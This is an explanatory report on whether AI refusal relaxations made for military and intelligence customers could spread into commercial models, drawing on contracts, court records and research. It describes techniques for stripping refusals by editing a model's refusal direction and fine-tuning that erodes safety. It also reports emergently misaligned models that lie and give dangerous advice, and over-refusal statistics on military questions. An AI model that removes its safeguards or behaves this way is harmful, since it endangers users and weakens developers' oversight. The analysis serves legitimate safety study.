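# Whether AI behavior tuned for government customers spreads into commercial models

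## How one base model becomes several products

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sell them to governments, businesses and the public. Some national security agencies receive a government variant, a model or configuration that differs from the public product. These differences can include a relaxation, which is any change that lets a customer do something the public product would refuse or the public terms would forbid. For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude, says its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

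Suppose an agency gets a model like that, and a year later the same company's public model also refuses less than it did. Nobody appears to have documented a case where the first change caused the second, and the order of events is weak evidence because companies adjust their public models with nearly every release. It helps to first identify where in the product the company made the change. A chatbot is a set of trained numbers with several other components around it, and the company can loosen any one of these while leaving the rest alone. Only some of these changes can pass from one model to the next through training.

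### What training puts into the weights

A language model computes its answers from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and test report released with two recent Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists their pretraining data as material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. This stage produces the base model, which has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant and does not consistently refuse requests.

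Relaxing restrictions at this stage would mean changing the text used to train the model. A developer that normally filters out certain weapons material might, hypothetically, leave it in because a defense customer needs a model that understands it. Every model the company then built on that base would have that knowledge, but a model's willingness to explain what it knows comes mostly from the next stage.

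In post-training, the developer uses examples and rewards to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and keep a certain manner. A written standard usually guides this work. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's standard. According to its preface, it covers only "mainline, general-access Claude models", and some models that Anthropic builds for specialized uses "don't fully fit this constitution". The preface doesn't identify those models or explain how they differ.

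A company can relax a model's restrictions in post-training by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The clearest public example is GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for security professionals, which OpenAI introduced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI fine-tuned it to lower "the refusal boundary for legitimate cybersecurity work". It also helps users analyze compiled software for malware and vulnerabilities without the source code. OpenAI at first offered it only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, citing the model's permissiveness.

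In a case like this, the relaxation is in the weights. An engineer who copies the weights, starts a new training run from them, or uses the model to write training examples for another model is also working with the relaxation, even if no one remembers it is there.

Developers also keep versions of their models that they don't sell. Anthropic describes "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which it uses in testing. A company with no government customers can therefore have a more permissive version of its commercial model, so finding one wouldn't show that a government contract had influenced the company's models.

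Whether a relaxation spreads depends on the fork point, the stage of training at which the government variant and the commercial model separate. Both models inherit the training done before the fork, while later changes to one branch stay there unless someone transfers them to the other. A company might fork right after pretraining and give each model its own post-training, or it might finish the commercial model first and fine-tune a copy, as OpenAI's description of GPT-5.4-Cyber suggests it did. With a late fork, the extra training on the copy doesn't change the finished commercial model, but it can affect the next one, depending on which model engineers start from. The next model won't inherit the relaxation if they start from the ordinary branch or a fresh base model. They might instead start from the more permissive copy because it is better at something, in which case the next model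 begins with the relaxation, and further post-training may or may not remove it.

### What surrounds the weights

The same model weights can produce quite different behavior depending on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's conversation. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published standard for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no later message can override them. Next come system-level rules, which only OpenAI can set, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model and from users. OpenAI says it has a system level because it may want different rules depending on where it serves the model or on user characteristics such as age. It could in principle set different rules for a government agency's deployment too.

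In principle, a system message could loosen many restrictions for one customer while leaving the root rules in force, though OpenAI concedes that its production models don't yet fully follow the document that sets out those rules. The message doesn't change the model's weights, so the model behaves as before once the message is removed. It is also hard to see from outside, and OpenAI notes that developers who use its models may not know a system message exists, let alone what is in it.

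A system prompt can change a model's behavior considerably without changing its weights. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of its responses gave no help with the harm. On claude.ai, the consumer site, with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt, 99.53% gave none. The share that gave some help therefore fell from about one in nineteen to fewer than one in two hundred. The one-in-nineteen figure overstates how often the model did something alarming, because Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted as help some answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

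Without a system prompt, the older Fable 5 gave harmless responses 96.94% of the time, somewhat more often than the new model. On claude.ai the two models were nearly the same, at 99.54% and 99.53%, so someone who tested only the consumer site would have missed the change in the underlying model. Anthropic's account does not connect that change to a government customer.

A refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that a model declines to fulfil, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the set. Anthropic's score on harmful requests isn't strictly a refusal rate, because it also counts a response as harmless if it steers the user somewhere safer. Its score on benign requests is a refusal rate. The model declined 0.34% of sensitive but acceptable requests on claude.ai, against 0.59% for Fable 5. "The model refuses less" could describe this drop, which almost everyone would call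 an improvement, or a model that has begun to help people build weapons.

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" is ambiguous in the same way. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found it in a contract document, but OpenAI and the Pentagon say the signed version does not contain it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, took it as probably meaning little or no safeguards, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. She may be right, but a narrower reading, that the customer wanted fewer refusals of legitimate military paperwork, fits the phrase equally well.

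The next layer consists of classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers and can block them without changing the model's weights. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* describes classifiers in Claude Fable 5 that flagged requests in fields such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The system either refused a flagged request or handed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified the user of the switch.

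Because the classifier is separate from the model, a company can sell one model as two products. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is the general release. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of the safeguards for vetted individuals and organizations, starting with the life sciences, and Anthropic planned to do the same for cybersecurity. Both products use the same model, so there is no fork point, and turning off a classifier for a vetted laboratory does not change the public product.

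When two products run on the same weights, the company can't retrain the model for one group of customers without retraining it for the other. If it wanted the restricted product's model to refuse less by training, and not merely to run without a filter, it would have to make the shared weights more permissive and rely on classifiers to restrict everyone else's use. The public model would then be more permissive underneath its filters from its first day, and how much the public noticed would depend on those filters. The design makes this possible, but Anthropic hasn't said that it trained Mythos 5.1 that way.

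The outermost layer is the contract. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company tailor its use restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. Bans on uses such as weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations stay in place, and the exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in Anthropic's classification of risk. An earlier announcement, *Expanding access to Claude for government*, mentions work against human trafficking and the detection of covert influence campaigns. An analyst covered by such an exception may do things that would break the rules for an ordinary customer, but the contract doesn't change the model, which may still refuse to help.

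A government customer can get looser contract terms without getting a looser model, so claims about the terms and claims about the model need separate evidence. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" but supplied the same ChatGPT that everyone else gets, guardrails included, whereas Google and xAI accepted the clause and also removed some restrictions at the level of the model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists separate protections for its later agreement on classified networks: a safety-trained model, classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates itself, delivery only through the cloud, and contract terms. This is the company's own description of its deal.

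The important distinction is between relaxations in the weights and relaxations in the terms, prompts or filters around them. A user who notices that a chatbot has become more obliging usually can't tell which kind is responsible. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*. They gave several commercial models the same checklist for analyzing AI policy documents, and the models differed consistently in what they picked out. The researchers could not say whether pretraining data, fine-tuning, product design, system prompts or ordinary variation between runs explained the differences, and guessed that all of them played a part. Companies' announcements don't always help. When Anthropic stated that Claude Gov refuses less, for example, it did not say which layer it had changed.

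### What counts as migration

Migration means that a relaxation made for government customers causes a commercial model to become more permissive. Without that relaxation, the commercial model would have been stricter. Nobody can observe that stricter model, so the best available evidence is records of what went into the training and why people at the company made their decisions.

The causal test also rules out cases in which a single decision changes both models at different times. Suppose a company's leadership decides its models refuse too much, and the company updates the government variant in spring and the public model in autumn. The timing looks like migration, but the leadership's decision caused both changes, and the public model would have changed even if the government contract had been cancelled.

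Three other events resemble migration. One is a security failure in which somebody steals the weights of a government variant and posts them online. The public then has access to a permissive model, which could cause serious damage, but the company's commercial model is unchanged.

Another case is a commercial customer who asks for looser treatment and gets it. In OpenAI's cyber program, customers who verify their identity get versions of existing models with less friction on security work, and those who go through further checks can request GPT-5.4-Cyber. Vetted access to Mythos 5.1 is similar. A bank's security team might end up with much the same permissions as an agency's, while the default product that everyone else uses doesn't change. It would start to look like migration if the company kept approving more customers until looser treatment became the default, and did so because the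 government work had made it seem normal.

A developer may also loosen a commercial model for its own commercial or technical reasons, such as complaints about needless refusals. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, which block defensive security work less often than Fable 5's did. This is probably the hardest of the three explanations to rule out, because it happens routinely and produces the same visible result as migration.

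Migration proper could take four routes:

- Through a shared base, the company builds the relaxation into the model before the fork point, and the government variant and the commercial model both inherit it.
- Through reused data, examples or model outputs that the company produced for government work go into the training of a later commercial model.
- Through merged runs, the company combines government and commercial training in one run, or combines the weights of the two finished models, perhaps to avoid maintaining both.
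- Through company rules and habits, the people who write behavior standards, set classifiers and draft terms come to treat what they allow the government as normal for everyone.

A retrained government variant could affect the public product through any of the four routes. A looser contract or a switched-off classifier doesn't change the weights, so it would most likely affect the public product through people, the last route. But if a company later trained a commercial model on conversations that took place with the filters off, that model could itself become more permissive.

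## What developers have changed for national security customers

In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. Each company agreed to build prototype AI tools for the military for up to $200 million. The contracts are the obvious place to look for changes to the models, but only parts of them are public. The Intercept, a news outlet, sued for the documents and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI's contract in the set covers classified networks. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents.

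The rest of the public record consists of company announcements, court filings and press reports, some of which rest on unnamed sources. It is much fuller for Anthropic than for other developers, mostly because Anthropic and the government went to court. Anthropic therefore has the longest list of known relaxations, but it may not have relaxed its restrictions the most.

### Anthropic

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for U.S. national security agencies that work in classified environments. Anthropic said the models refuse less when handling classified information, better understand intelligence and defense documents, are more proficient in certain languages, and analyze cybersecurity data better. It also said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. It gave no figures for how much less they refuse and no examples of requests that Claude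 Gov accepts but the public Claude refuses.

In 2026, the government barred Anthropic from federal work in a dispute over usage restrictions, and the company sued. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", so at least part of what distinguishes that version is in the weights. The complaint also describes Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse" requests that Anthropic would prohibit in a civilian setting. The natural reading is that the fine-tuning reduced refusals, but the complaint doesn't connect the two. In principle, the fine-tuning could have taught the model languages and document formats while a different system prompt made it more willing to comply.

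The complaint also describes a broader relaxation than the announcement does. The lawyers say Claude Gov helps more readily with tasks such as "handling classified documents, military operations, or threat analysis". A public chatbot has some reason to be cautious with a document marked secret, because the person who pasted it in may have no right to it. That reason mostly disappears on a network where every user has a clearance, and a relaxation limited to such documents would matter little to ordinary customers if it spread. But "military operations" could cover anything from scheduling trucks to planning a strike, and the complaint doesn't narrow it down. The one limit the lawyers give is that Anthropic has neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

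In August 2026 a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the most detailed public account of how Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude. The court describes three layers of protection on the commercial version: its training, real-time safeguards against harmful activity, and a usage policy.

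Claude Gov has only a limited version of the real-time safeguards. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block an answer or affect the model in any other way. This change is in the classifier layer, so restoring the ordinary safeguards would reverse it.

The usage policy for the military is also looser. As of January 2026, it permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The permission for offensive cyber operations is surprising because Anthropic's published policy on exceptions for government customers keeps the ban on malicious cyber operations. Either the military's terms allowed more than the published exceptions, or Anthropic doesn't regard a lawful military operation as malicious.

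Anthropic's usage policy for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, when the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. The District Court found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy on the military and cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

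The court treated these facts as undisputed by the government. Much of the technical detail comes from Anthropic's own evidence, and nobody inspected Claude Gov's weights for the case.

The order also describes how, in 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court doesn't explain how. They could have adjusted a filter or a prompt, or given the agency a different model. At the time of the refusals, commercial Claude was still turning down some work that Anthropic was willing to allow for a government customer.

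Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude Gov model, it can't alter the model or shut it down. To update it, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. For each generation, Anthropic therefore chooses again where in training to split the Gov model from the commercial one. Anthropic doesn't specify that point in its descriptions of Claude Gov, though the phrase "fine-tuned version of Claude" suggests that the split comes late, from a finished or nearly finished commercial model. If so, the relaxation came too late to affect the commercial model of the same generation, but it remains unclear what Anthropic used to build the next one.

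It is also unclear which written standard guides Claude Gov's post-training. The preface to Claude's constitution says that some specialized models don't fully fit the document, and Claude Gov is an obvious candidate for one of them. The constitution also says that Anthropic will keep evaluating how to make sure its models meet the document's core objectives as it develops specialized products.

An Anthropic spokesperson has said that the company wouldn't necessarily train models for the U.S. military on the same constitution, but also that it did not offer alternate constitutions to specialized customers "at this time". It is unclear from these statements what Anthropic uses for these customers. The constitution's preface at least keeps the exception separate from the public standard on paper, so Anthropic could train a looser model for an agency without loosening the rules for everyone.

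### OpenAI

The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from a list of what OpenAI was to deliver to the Pentagon, in P00003, an update to the 2025 contract. One item was "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for unspecified "national security problem sets". P00003 defines Mission Models as OpenAI models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document signed by both sides indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003 on February 6, 2026.

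OpenAI told Biddle that the released document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

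The lawyer's first answer is evidence for The Intercept's reading, but an official checking a mislabelled file could confirm the wrong thing in good faith. OpenAI's denial is categorical, and the final text would disprove it if it were false, which is some reason to believe it. The Pentagon's denial is narrower. Its spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if an earlier signed version had contained it and since been replaced. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language, so the dispute is about what OpenAI agreed to.

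On February 27 OpenAI signed another update, extending the deal to classified networks. The released copy has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept some obligation concerning Mission Models, under a definition the public can't read. Even the disputed definition wouldn't show which layer OpenAI would change, since it could lower refusal rates through training, the system-level message or, if blocked requests count as refusals, the classifiers. The word "refinement" weakly suggests training.

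The day after signing, OpenAI wrote that it was not supplying the department with "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It said it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work, and that other developers, which it did not name, had reduced or removed theirs. If accurate, this rules out a model stripped of its safety training, but not one that refuses much less than the public model. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse less in one field, and presumably wouldn't describe that model as having its guardrails off. The company also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical safeguards it runs around the model, which leaves it free to loosen them.

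The contract terms are looser than an ordinary customer's. They let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" and forbid the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In March 2026 OpenAI and the department added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

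OpenAI's deal for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, came earlier in February and covers a separate deployment. The evidence suggests that OpenAI relaxed only the contract terms for it, not the model's behavior. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI lifted many of its usual usage restrictions but kept some safeguards. This is consistent with Albergotti's report that ChatGPT was unchanged, if the lifted restrictions were contractual. In that case, a logistics officer would be allowed to make requests that the usual terms prohibit, but would get the same answers as a civilian.

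By September 1, 2026 the platform also had ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*, both are custom variants for the department's three million military and civilian staff. The uses it lists for ChatGPT Mil are mainly routine office work and long documents. The Pentagon wanted to keep what its staff type away from the systems that analyze consumer data, so the customization may have more to do with data than with behavior. The article doesn't mention refusals, so ChatGPT Mil may be no more permissive than the commercial model.

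### Google and xAI

For Google and xAI, the main evidence of a change to the model itself is Albergotti's remark in February 2026 that they "even removed some model-level restrictions". Neither company had responded to his request for comment when the article appeared. The phrase implies that the companies changed more than their written terms. Taken literally, it means they changed the weights, but a reporter might also use "model-level" for a different system prompt or a less sensitive filter, and one clause in a news article is not enough to establish that the weights changed.

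The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays a report from the news outlet The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose" and commits Google to helping the government adjust Google's safety filters on request. OpenAI, by contrast, says it controls its own safety stack on classified networks. Safety filters are usually classifiers separate from the model, so adjusting them probably wouldn't change the model's weights. The report doesn't establish that the government has requested any adjustments.

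The agreement includes a statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said that such wording has no legal force, because the government could use the system in those ways without breaching the contract. The agreement also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. More than 600 Google employees had urged the company to refuse all classified work, partly because Google's representatives would be unable to find out how the military was using the technology.

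Even less is publicly known about xAI. The company has a classified contract with the Pentagon, and Grok for Government is on GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon says it will help with tasks such as market research and supply-chain management. Neither fact shows whether the government's Grok refuses less than the public one or, if it does, which layer xAI changed.

### How often models refuse military requests

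None of these accounts includes a refusal rate for a government variant. The closest published measurements are of public models and come from EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for the military. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions. U.S. Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without AI help, aiming for requests that soldiers would commonly make and that a model was likely to refuse.

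The researchers searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't". When they found one, a second language model classified the answer as a refusal, an evasion or an honest admission that the tested model lacked the information. They counted blank responses separately because they assumed a filter around the tested model had blocked the answer.

Refusal rates varied enormously between companies:

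| Public model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Comparing companies' public models at a single moment can't isolate the effect of American government contracts, because companies evidently differ in how they treat military questions for reasons unrelated to those contracts. Anthropic had a government variant early, and its public model refused far less than OpenAI's, which is consistent with migration. But the public model that answered most often came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that isn't among the Pentagon's four contractors.

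The blank responses are more useful, because they show roughly how much each layer contributes. If the researchers' assumption is right, filters blocked about one in eight of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses. The model itself refused a third of the questions, and removing the filters would not change those refusals. A company that wanted a low refusal rate on questions like these would also have to change the weights or the system prompt.

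Military training alone doesn't necessarily make a model refuse less. EdgeRunner had already tuned gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI publishes, on military material. The tuned version refused 96.7% of the questions, compared with 97.0% for the original. FitzGerald and colleagues then edited the tuned model's weights to suppress the internal pattern associated with refusing, and refusals fell to 29.0%. The edited model did about 2% worse on average at other military tasks. A model that a company says it has adapted for defense work may therefore refuse as often as before, but a company that wants fewer refusals can get them with little loss in the model's other abilities.

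EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that public models serve soldiers badly, and its researchers chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often soldiers run into refusals in daily work. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no refusals when it tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. A typical question is about what limits an attack that would kill civilians. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, but the researchers had screened them for violent content beforehand to avoid setting off safety filters.

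GPT-5 Mini, which was included in both tests, refused 94.7% of EdgeRunner's questions and answered an average of 94.3% of the law and ethics questions correctly. DeepSeek R1 answered more often than any other public model in EdgeRunner's test, but it was one of the less steady models in the law and ethics test, where it refused questions in nine of the twelve categories.

GPT-5 Mini would meet a contract requirement for "minimal refusal rates" on questions about military law without any changes, but meeting the same requirement on EdgeRunner's questions would take a very different model. Outsiders can't tell how much the Pentagon wanted refusals reduced without seeing the "national security problem sets" that OpenAI's contract refers to.

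### The relaxations by developer

| Developer | Relaxation | Layer | Source | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Gov refuses less over classified documents, military operations and threat analysis | Probably weights | Anthropic's announcement; Anthropic's complaint | Size of the change and the fork point are unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Gov's monitoring can't block answers | Classifiers | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | Undisputed in court |
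| Anthropic | Military terms permit foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | Contract | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | Undisputed in court; fit with the published exceptions is unclear |
| OpenAI | "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" | Unknown | Biddle | OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in the final contract |
| OpenAI | All lawful uses, on GenAI.mil and on classified networks | Contract | Albergotti; OpenAI | OpenAI says its technical safeguards remain; settings on classified networks are unknown |
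| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil, possibly with no relaxation of the model | Unknown | TechRadar | Whether it refuses less than public ChatGPT |
| Google | Some "model-level restrictions" removed | Unknown | Albergotti | No company comment; meaning of "model-level" |
| Google | Safety filters adjustable at the government's request | Probably classifiers | The Decoder | One unnamed source; whether Google has adjusted any |
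| xAI | Some "model-level restrictions" removed | Unknown | Albergotti | No company comment; whether Grok for Government includes the change |

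## Whether a narrow relaxation stays narrow

Companies describe their relaxations as narrow, covering classified material for Claude Gov and security work for GPT-5.4-Cyber. These descriptions cover the changes each company intended. If training a model to be less cautious with secret documents also made it less cautious about fraud or self-harm, much more could spread to a commercial model, most of it unrelated to defense.

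No public account of a government variant describes such side effects or rules them out. The evidence comes from experiments on other models, many of them small. In some of these experiments, researchers deliberately trained the models to behave badly.

### How training on one kind of request affects others

A language model uses largely the same weights for every request, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights to make the answers in the training examples more likely. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of conversations in which an analyst pastes in a secret report and gets a summary. The model could fit those examples by becoming more helpful with classified documents, with people who sound official, or with everyone. The examples alone don't determine which of these it learns, so the training can also change how it responds to requests the developer never had in mind.

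How far a narrow relaxation spreads depends partly on what else is in the training data. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) found that training a model to decline one category of question raised its refusal rate from about 0% to about 15% on ordinary trivia, and from about 40% to about 50% in other categories. Pairing each refusal with a similar question that the model should answer stopped the spread. A developer that wanted more compliance in one area could presumably limit the spread by including similar requests that the model should still refuse.

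Training can also have a narrow effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version's training data, only the answers to requests containing one chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256, included an explicit refusal. Afterward, each version complied less often with harmless questions containing its keyword, but about as often as before with other harmless questions. But both experiments made models refuse more, and training them to refuse less may not generalize in the same way.

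The best-known evidence on models refusing less after fine-tuning comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models that are now very old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 2, on ordinary instruction-following examples with no harmful content. They then tested the models on 330 requests in 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade each answer for harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the most harmful grade on 5.5% of the requests before the training and 31.8% after training on a public dataset called Alpaca. The Llama model's share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

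Nobody had taught either model to help with anything harmful. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. The damage also varied by type of harm. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, so a test of hate speech alone might have missed much of the damage.

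Later studies have found the same effect in newer models, but not in all of them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, includes two medical models fine-tuned from the general-purpose Qwen3. The smaller one scored 4.50 for safety, against 5.60 for the original, and the larger one scored 4.85, against 6.40. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), even training on school math problems substantially weakened safety in two small models, though less than harmful data did. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made some models less safe and one, UltraMedical, consistently safer. The military fine-tuning that FitzGerald and colleagues tested barely changed refusals. Specialized training seems to carry a substantial risk of weakening refusals, but it doesn't always do so.

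These studies also don't all measure the same thing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models for both compliance and harm, and found that they complied more often than they produced anything harmful. So if a government variant's refusal rate on an unrelated topic fell by 20 points, the amount of harmful help it gave might rise by much less.

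### Whether refusal has a single control

One possible reason for the spread is that a model uses the same internal mechanism to refuse very different requests. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and researchers look in them for patterns, or "directions", that go with particular behaviors. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a single direction that largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

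Suppressing that direction made the models mostly stop refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

If that explanation were complete, a narrow relaxation would be very hard to achieve, because weakening refusals about hacking would weaken them on every other topic. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later described families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested.

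*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crime, and questions too vague to answer. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. But strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

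When Joad and colleagues suppressed the main safety direction, refusals collapsed across several safety categories, including crime and hate speech. The models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories, such as those that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, but losing most of those refusals would do little harm. The result therefore gives little reassurance that a relaxation for government customers would stay narrow.

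These experiments intervened directly on a model's internals, which is cruder than training. Joad and colleagues found some components shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to particular kinds, and they argue that direct interventions obscure the difference. Careful training could in principle change only the specific components. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) claim to have reduced refusals specifically for cybersecurity in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. They work for Cracken AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in the result.

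A model that refuses less may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate internal signals for "this request is harmful" and "refuse". In some cases the harm signal remained after an attack suppressed the refusal. If the same is true of a government model tuned to refuse less, later training might restore its refusals fairly easily, but that is a guess.

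### When bad training examples change more than refusals

Narrow training can also affect behavior unrelated to refusing. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

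The control experiments matter more here than the main result. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of training data with the same insecure code, but in which the user asks for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this set did not become broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. The original team's explanation was that a model can account for the code without assuming that the assistant is malicious. Training examples for a government variant would resemble this second set more closely than the first, because the customer has asked for the work and has a lawful reason to want it.

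OpenAI researchers reproduced the broader effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, then tested it on 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Bad advice in any of the eight fields produced more misalignment than insecure code did, and correct advice produced none.

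Wang and colleagues also tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which is probably the closest published comparison to a model with relaxed refusals. OpenAI had removed refusals from its training examples and rewarded it for answering every request. It scored 7% on the misalignment test. Some failures were very serious, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but they fell in a few narrow areas. Training the model to comply did not make it generally malicious, whereas training on bad advice did.

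The helpful-only models may still be a worse starting point for further training. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving bad advice, a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. They didn't see this difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples. If a company built its next commercial model from a relaxed one, mistakes in its later rewards might therefore cause more trouble, although the evidence for this is one experiment with one older model.

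The researchers looked inside the models for an explanation and found a feature, which they called a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models, and activating a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to web text about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that the pattern exists before fine-tuning begins, which would explain why bad code and bad medical advice have such similar effects. If this is right, the danger for a government variant would depend on whether its training examples read like the work of a villain or of a professional, but nobody has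 published a test of that.

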